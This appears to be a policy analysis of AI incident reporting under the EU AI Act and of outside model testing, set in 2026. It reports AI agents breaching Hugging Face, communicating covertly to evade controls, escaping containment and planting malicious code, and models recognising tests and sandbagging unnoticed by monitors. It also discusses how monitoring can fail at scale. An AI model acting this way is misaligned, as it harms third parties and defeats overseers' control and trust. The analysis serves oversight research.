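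Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed a report on this incident but wouldn't say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it. The conflict may come from a misunderstanding about which report Regnier meant. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes him on the wiki and then mentions only "an incident report" from OpenAI, which could be the one on Hugging Face. The Reuters account is probably right because it is more specific, but it doesn't show that OpenAI filed on time. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing the date it received the report.

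On 11 September independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A week later the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the Commission told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report.

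| Incident | When it happened | Known harm | Who found it | When the AI Office learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Servers compromised; some private data and credentials taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | By 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Three organisations | Before 30 July | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, in a search of its records | By 30 July, from Anthropic |
| German wiki | From May | No measurable harm shown | Outside researchers | By 7 September; date of any report undisclosed |
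| RubyGems | May | Disputed | Outside researchers | By 18 September, without a formal report |

The two less serious cases came first, and reports of them might have been the most useful to officials. If OpenAI had reported the agents' unauthorised messages within 15 days of its staff noticing them in late May, the AI Office would have known by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It couldn't yet compel an answer, but it could have asked whether the tests were still running and who was monitoring them. The Act doesn't require such a report, because the agents had not yet seriously harmed anyone.

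A regulator that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to hear about cases like these. Suppose an agent copies part of its own code to a rented server, finds that it lacks the rest and gives up. Nobody is hurt, and the server bill is $40. The next agent might complete the copy, which the company would then have no way to switch off. The Code's request for data on related near misses applies only to reports on incidents that have already done harm.

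### Whether OpenAI owed a report on Hugging Face

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report even the most serious case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell outside the reporting rules. He says that the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market.

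Küsters's argument is good for a single unreleased model, which is how he describes the case, but two models took part. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) named them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it later said was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. Sol was already on sale, so Article 55 applied to it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the version of Sol in the test and the version OpenAI's customers use are the same model, because both came from one pre-training run. This weakens any reply from OpenAI that the tested version wasn't the product its customers use because researchers had reduced its safeguards.

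Sol's part in the breach was fairly small, however. The research prototype drove the main attack, while Sol agents repeated one of the intrusions and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Taken alone, the copying would hardly count as serious damage to property, and it would breach fundamental-rights law only if the data included personal information. A duty to report is therefore less certain under the Act's own definition than under the Code. OpenAI had signed the Code, and the whole attack was clearly a serious cybersecurity breach in which Sol was involved, so OpenAI probably owed a report within five days.

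If OpenAI had tested only the research prototype, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same damage, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it. The Commission would have had to show either that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which it has told MLex is possible, or that an attack on a real company is no longer a test. Officials would therefore have had a clear right to hear about the breach only because a less capable model was also involved. This may explain the warning about future cases, since developers do their most worrying tests on models they haven't released.

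The Commission may have another argument that doesn't depend on internal use. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, and said it began the reinforcement learning for its new research models in May and June. If OpenAI built the prototype on the same pre-training run as a model it sold, the two would count as one model under the guidelines, already on the market. A developer could avoid this by pre-training its research models separately, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Few would spend that much only to avoid a reporting duty, though some might train separately for other reasons.

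OpenAI did report the breach, but this doesn't show that the law required it to, because a company under so much public attention loses little by filing a report it may not owe. OpenAI also faced no risk of a fine that month, because the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August. Küsters wants the Commission to state, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release tests. This would take little effort and could remove developers' incentive to read the exemption as broadly as possible.

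### The same breach under American state laws

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach to its own state government. In July Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with the shared definition of a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois law. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and Hugging Face suffered no such harm.

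The fourth category doesn't require harm, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had used stolen information to pass their developer's test, which looks deceptive, but they may have used every means available without trying to hide it. OpenAI's August account makes deception harder to prove, because some agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party without authorisation. Küsters concludes that concealment wasn't the main problem. But agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found hidden ways to talk to each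 other, and a prosecutor could call that a technique for getting around controls.

The element about evaluations favours reporting. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. A developer could object that removing a model's safeguards and asking it to hack invites this kind of behaviour.

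They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because a theft of test answers is far less severe than mass death. OpenAI has since weakened that objection by calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing that its models' present abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. A regulator could quote this to the company, but OpenAI published it about six weeks after the breach, when a report would have been less useful.

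A duty to report is unlikely to apply when every element must be met at once, even if each element is arguable. If a lawyer puts the chances at 50% for deception, 80% for the element about evaluations and 30% for increased risk, and treats them as independent, the chance that the company must report is 12% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3). Nobody could estimate those chances well in the first days after an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that to decide whether it must report, a company needs the information that a report is supposed to produce.

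They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The wiki and the late-May messages would both have met that test. The states could keep their current narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. Companies would complain about reporting trivial faults, and too many reports could make the important ones hard to find. A periodic summary of minor cases would reduce both problems.

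The European duty also requires more detail than the state laws, which require little more than the date and a brief summary. Under the Code, a company must describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the likely cause. Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company means to take. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face incident: how hard the escape was, whether anything similar had happened before, and when OpenAI planned to resume testing. A good European report would cover most of this, although the AI Office has no duty to share it with Americans.

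### What the Commission did next

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, its officials stressed that developers need proper monitoring and said they might follow up more formally. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first information requests. MLex reported that they went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers got no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

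OpenAI and Anthropic did receive requests. The AI Office had found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She added that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. According to Constantin, she had told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

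To answer that question, OpenAI would have to describe how it trains and tests models it may never sell, which is more than a typical product regulation requires. But the company could refuse to discuss unreleased models, arguing that the research exemption puts them outside the Act. The Commission would then have to defend its reading of the exemption in court.

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Its 60 independent experts include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stix of Apollo Research and Herbosch. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These topics bear much more directly on the risk drivers than the documents a provider normally files do. An alert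 could give officials a reason to investigate when a company has told them nothing, although most panel members have no access to a developer's internal records.

In mid-October the Commission was still gathering information on both companies and had publicly accused neither of breaking the Act. Two months is reasonable for a first inquiry into a technical subject, but it is a long time in AI development. OpenAI had stopped and restarted some of its most important training before the inquiry produced any public result.

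### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI paused training twice after the breach. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. On 26 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. The company also moved staff to security and alignment, and said the work had come at significant cost and delayed its research.

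OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the rules that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before it moves a model from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

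These changes affect all three risk drivers, since OpenAI changed how it trains, put a check on internal deployment, and gave up time in the race. If foreign reporting rules had caused them, they would be the best evidence that such rules can reduce catastrophic risk. The argument that European rules caused the changes rests mainly on timing and subject matter. The Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August, 16 days before OpenAI announced the first pause. The second pause came four weeks after the information requests, and the later containment rules address what the AI Office was asking about.

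But in its August account, OpenAI cited the breach itself and the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to finish, as the causes. It didn't mention the AI Act or the AI Office. The first pause also began before the AI Office sent its requests, and the company began tightening its security within days of discovering the breach. The immediate cause of the second pause was a new containment failure, which would have alarmed the company's managers whatever the law required.

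American authorities were pressing OpenAI at the same time. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to it in August asking for more details about the breach, according to CyberScoop, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, the day the AI Office sent its requests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reported on a private lawsuit at the end of September, which OpenAI called meritless. That lawsuit came too late to explain either pause, but the letters and the subpoena could have contributed to the second pause.

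Public exposure probably mattered more than any of these. The break-in was world news, current and former employees of AI companies were voicing their fears in public, and in mid-September the heads of the leading developers agreed to do more on safety. OpenAI might well have paused without any law. Suppose the chance of a pause was 90% without the European rules and 95% with them. The rules would then have added only five percentage points, and we could infer almost nothing about their effect from the pause itself.

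The European rules could have had a larger effect on details that the public never saw. A company that has to describe its corrective measures to the AI Office may choose more thorough ones or finish them sooner. Clear evidence of this would be a report or letter, written before the change and released by OpenAI or the Commission, in which officials asked for it. OpenAI's public statements contain no such evidence, so the best current estimate is that the company's own alarm and public embarrassment caused most of the change, with some contribution from European and American regulators.

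### Incidents that a developer hasn't noticed

A developer can report only the incidents it notices. Hugging Face spotted the July attack before OpenAI did, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents. In each case, somebody outside the company could see traces of the agents' work. If an agent had quietly altered the training data of its successor, all the traces would have been on the developer's computers. The AI Office would have learned of it only if the developer's monitoring had caught the change or an employee had spoken up.

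The Code's deadlines could discourage a company from looking for incidents, since they start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The usual reply is that a duty to report gives a company reason to look, and the legal text supports this. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, so a company that did no monitoring might be in breach before anything went wrong. The Code also suggests ways of finding incidents, such as reading media reports and research papers and making it easy for users and others to report problems.

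Whether this is enough depends on the chance of a fine. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $5 million a year, and there is a 50% chance each year of an incident that monitoring would find. Reporting the incident costs $20 million in staff time, delay and unwelcome attention. If the developer doesn't monitor, outsiders discover the incident 30% of the time, and the Commission then imposes the $300 million maximum fine from the earlier example.

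Monitoring costs the company an average of $15 million a year (5 + 0.5 × 20), while not monitoring costs $45 million (0.5 × 0.3 × 300), so the company has a financial reason to monitor. But if the Commission imposed the fine in only one case out of four, not monitoring would cost about $11 million, less than monitoring. On these numbers, monitoring is cheaper only if the Commission fines more than a third of the companies whose failures outsiders expose. The threat of a fine gives a company no reason to monitor for incidents that outsiders could never discover.

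The calculation leaves out a developer's own interest in finding such failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which would alarm any company, regulated or not. But that interest was evidently too weak before July, because OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct and hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

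Küsters doubts that such monitoring can work at scale. A suspicious passage is much harder to pick out from millions of records than to recognise once an investigator knows where to look. Suppose a developer's agents make ten million attempts at tasks in a month, and in 100 of them an agent tries to break out. A monitor that catches all 100 but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless attempts would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. A large company could check that many alerts with enough staff or a second AI model. With a hundred times as many attempts, it would have to leave most alerts unchecked or accept a monitor that misses more of the real breakout attempts.

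OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as Sol with access to software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company will therefore notice more incidents and have more to report under the Code when they do serious harm. On 16 September it also revealed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for disclosing such behaviour faster, though it can change that framework at any time.

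The AI Office's whistleblower channel could help with failures that a developer's staff have seen but its managers haven't reported. The team that noticed the agents' messages knew in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that something was wrong. A member of that team could have told the AI Office, if they had thought the matter serious enough to risk their job. Küsters suggests going further and copying aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Such investigators could have searched OpenAI's records for the earlier incidents after the July breach, instead of leaving outside researchers to discover them in September.

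## What outside testing finds and what it changes

Outside testers can look for faults that a developer's own staff have missed or would rather not find. A foreign body that wants to test a frontier model can get access in three ways: the Code of Practice requires developers to bring in external evaluators, the European Commission can order access under the AI Act, and a developer can agree to a government's request.

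### Who gets to test a model, and when

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, independent external evaluators must test a systemic-risk model as part of the full risk assessment before its first sale. The company must give them enough time, computing power and information. Where appropriate, they also get the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who asks the finished product for help with a virus may learn only that it refuses, so testers use the version without refusals to see what a thief, or a user who gets around the safeguards, could obtain.

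A company can skip outside tests if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment or was on sale before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, so this exemption rarely helps a developer whose model sets records. A company can also skip outside tests if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so developers may use the second exemption often.

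After the launch, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to its least restricted counterpart. The company can't train on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It can normally hold back their findings for at most 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators using criteria it writes and publishes, and the measure doesn't cover a model it keeps for its own staff.

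The European Commission can ask for much more under Article 92. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows officials to request the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to alter its state while it runs. They can have every level of access that employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logs that record what they do, so the company cannot study the tests and prepare the model for them. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

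The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, but its independence rules may exclude some of the best candidates. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, which has a member on the Commission's Scientific Panel, also tests models for OpenAI. If the Commission applies the rule strictly, it will have to rely on academics and its own small staff.

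The UK's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to do anything, yet it has tested more frontier models than any EU body is known to have. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the institute has attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that the public doesn't have. OpenAI also gave the institute model versions without the usual refusals.

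| Route | Version tested | When | Time allowed | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | The model about to go on sale, and its least restricted version where appropriate | Before the first sale | At least 20 business days for most tests, as a guide | The evaluator, within confidentiality agreements |
| Code, Measure 3.5 | The most capable version on sale, and its least restricted counterpart | After the first sale | No set period | The evaluator, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days |
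| AI Act, Article 92 | Whatever the Commission specifies, including weights | When the Commission decides | The Commission sets the terms | The Commission; its experts must protect business secrets |
| Voluntary access | Whatever the developer offers | Before or after a sale | By agreement | By agreement |

### What the British tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let the British institute test how well it could carry out cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and Mythos was not penalized for setting off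 alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems after gaining access to their network.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five, so that result is weak evidence of improvement by itself. But the newer version had probably improved, because it also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which no model had completed before.

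Anthropic had already restricted Mythos to selected partners when it announced the model, so the British results didn't cause the restriction. There is no public sign that the results led Anthropic to change or delay anything, but they gave other governments an independent reason to take the danger seriously.

In a later test of what a model does without being asked, the institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it couldn't harm anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet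 access more explicitly, it still attacked such targets in two of 500 runs.

Clearer instructions therefore cut the attacks by about 97%, and any developer can write them with almost no effort. At the remaining rate of 0.4%, 10,000 runs would still produce about 40 attacks. OpenAI published the finding on 3 September, the day it released Astra. It had added monitoring and stricter isolation after the Hugging Face breach, but the system card doesn't attribute these safeguards to the British test or mention a delay.

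The weekly tests of biological safeguards are more closely tied to repairs, because OpenAI set them up to find weaknesses and fix them quickly. In an American test under the same programme, a US government team found a way past ChatGPT Agent's protections that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system tested, across several developers. But for some kinds of dangerous request, two models released six months apart differed greatly, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as the other's. Such improvements protect against customers who want help with a virus, but not against thieves or dangers inside the company.

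Outside testing can also create the dangers it is meant to detect. In another British test, GPT-5.6 Sol had open internet access but no clear rules for using it. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to get around account limits, and registered accounts with outside companies. It also used a public tunnelling service, which can connect a closed network to the internet. Giving a model with reduced safeguards to more testers creates more places from which it could escape or be stolen. The Code requires evaluators to have security procedures for this reason, but even the British institute, one of the most experienced testers in the world, left the rules unclear.

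### The EU's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 the British institute had access to Mythos, but the EU didn't. Anthropic had limited the model to a group of mostly American partners under its Project Glasswing programme. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives most of the dates for what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
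| May | 30 members of the European Parliament call for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access; Anthropic declines a parliamentary hearing |
| 29 May | Anthropic meets the Commission in San Francisco and offers access for ENISA |
| June | A US export directive forces Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 worldwide; Washington lifts it on 30 June |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
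| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the agency could not use it immediately. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides also had to settle how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European staff used Mythos, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. That is a reasonable worry, since ENISA would be showing the model flaws in European networks. The export directive then blocked any handover for part of June.

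ENISA waited five months from the announcement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a British estimate from February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, a pace that Mythos then exceeded. By the time ENISA could begin, the best models were probably at least twice as capable on that measure as at the announcement.

The access was also narrow. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence and didn't receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1; nor did the British institute. Defensive use means finding and fixing flaws in European software before attackers exploit them. This could prevent a serious attack on a hospital or a power grid, but officials learn little from it about how Anthropic trains the model or whether the model would sabotage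 its successor. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. ENISA's kind of testing would probably not have uncovered these incidents.

OpenAI was much quicker to give access. Its executive George Osborne wrote to the Commission in the spring to offer a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber when it received Astra in September. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release. OpenAI's speed doesn't show that the law worked, because a company that wants European customers has a commercial reason to be helpful while its rival is being criticised.

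It is also unclear whether the law influenced Anthropic's decision. ENISA got access five weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand models and fine companies that refused, but the Commission hasn't said whether that power made a difference. The UK had no such power and got the model first, which suggests that legal power is not the main thing a government needs. The UK did have a specialist institute with secure facilities and years of dealings with the developers. The EU is building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which may shorten the next wait more than the threat of fines would.

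The Commission could probably have ordered access to Mythos 5 from 2 August. Techzine describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely, as the same model with more restrictions. The Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as one model, so Mythos 5 was arguably on the EU market even though few Europeans could use it. If a company had never sold any version of a model, an order for access to it would raise the dispute over internal use again.

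### Evaluators inside the developer

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have seen far more than ENISA did. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

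These terms are much better than those METR had accepted four months earlier. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it in June (METR, 2026). Readers of such a report can't know whether the company would have approved a damning one.

Besides METR, Anthropic uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

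Evaluators embedded in a company can examine what the European rules mostly miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can watch a model develop during training and question the staff who decide how to use it. An embedded evaluator might discover that a coding agent is weakening the tests meant to catch it, while an official in Brussels would read about the agent months later or never.

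However, the evaluators can't make the company act. Gyges, a critic of the plan, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it free access to their models. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the objection about authority. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked. That would cause Anthropic some embarrassment, but nothing in the announced terms suggests it would break a law.

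Evaluators' financial ties to developers could become a larger problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. The Code requires an external evaluator to be financially independent of the developer, and the AI Office may doubt that a partner in such a large venture qualifies. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or report, or decided who should pay them.

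**The influence of foreign law.** Anthropic attributes the arrangement to a promise its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September and to an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with external auditors. Anthropic doesn't mention the AI Act. Developers had also given outsiders access to internal models before the Commission could fine anyone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

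The summer's escapes and the political reaction in the United States explain better than European law why Anthropic let outsiders watch training and internal use, where the Code requires no external evaluator. If European law had been the main cause, Anthropic would probably have offered only what that law asks for, which is tests of models about to go on sale, in time for the Model Report. European officials may still have contributed, because they asked about external evaluation in their August information requests and Amodei made his promise the next month. The Code had also made outside testing an expected part of selling an advanced model. The evidence supports a small role for foreign law, though letters between the AI Office and the companies could show a larger one.

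### What a good result is worth

Outside tests often come too late to affect training. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, including only two when it could run large numbers of tests while reading the model's reasoning. That is far less than the Code's 20 business days, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is only guidance and other evaluators may have had longer. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when Apollo tested it. A bad result could have led OpenAI to add a safeguard or postpone the launch, but would have been very unlikely to make it repeat months of training.

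Models also increasingly recognise tests. At a high reasoning setting, in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that it could learn little from low rates of misbehaviour, because the test was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

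A simple model shows how much recognition could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share q of runs and always behaves well in those. In the other runs it misbehaves at the rate m, as it would in real use. The tester then observes

observed rate = (1 − q) × m

If the observed rate is 0.17%, the real rate is only 0.34% if the model recognises half of the tests, but 17% if it recognises 99% of them. The tester therefore needs a good estimate of q, the share of tests the model recognises. Testers usually estimate it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning.

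That method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of medium length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra can also deliberately do badly in a test, when told to, without monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But a model that controls its written reasoning this well could recognise a test without writing that down, so the true value of q may be higher than the count suggests.

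A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The British institute noticed that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the 12% figure would overstate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly called their surroundings fake before taking unauthorised actions, so this belief does not guarantee safety. The institute was running further experiments to tell the two cases apart.

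One answer is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step in a simulated workspace. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these runs, far below the rate in Apollo's tests. It received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, and Sol received 73. Astra still did better when OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had said it suspected a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work. An outside body would need the company's private records to run such a test. Embedded evaluators may see those records, and the Commission could try to obtain them under Article 92.

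METR received a version of Sol without its usual safeguards, along with its raw reasoning, so that it could measure the model's ability without being misled by refusals. Testing a less restricted version gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do with a stolen model, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising a test. Repeated testing can reveal changes that a single test before launch would miss, as the two British tests of Mythos did within about a month.

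Even a perfect score is weak evidence against rare failures inside a company. The British institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in a simulated AI company. Suppose an evaluator sees no sabotage in 1,000 runs. A model that sabotaged 0.3% of its tasks would still pass that test about one time in 20 (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If the developer's agents carried out ten million tasks a month, that rate would mean 30,000 acts of sabotage a month. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

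No outside body is likely to pay for that many test runs, and the runs would still be simulations. A developer's real traffic is large enough to reveal rare failures if someone examines it well. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check how well the company's own monitoring works, but ENISA can't do that with a copy of Mythos for defensive use.

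## Whether disclosure slows or speeds the race

Disclosure could speed up the race between developers or slow it down. A company that learns its rival is close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead, but if it can check that its rival has slowed down, it may be willing to slow down too.

A developer that spends an extra month making a model safer gives its rivals a month to launch first. It alone loses customers and investment because of the delay, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the leading American companies were coming to agree that AI might soon have to slow down, and that none of them could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does.

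### A race between two developers

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

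A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but commercial rivalry could also make a team mind losing.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by going below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth to it. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut if

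s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival would get 0.2 whether it undercut the leader or held back, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

Both teams would prefer a race in which both took full precautions. The leader would still win, because it would keep its advantage of 0.2. Its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader alone took full precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8.

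The race becomes more dangerous as the lead shrinks. If Δ were 0.05, the leader would choose 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 90%. American developers do seem to be close together. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that they are "rarely more than a few months apart". Nobody knows how to convert months into Δ, so the model can't quantify the present danger.

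### The effect of knowing a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger changes with what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

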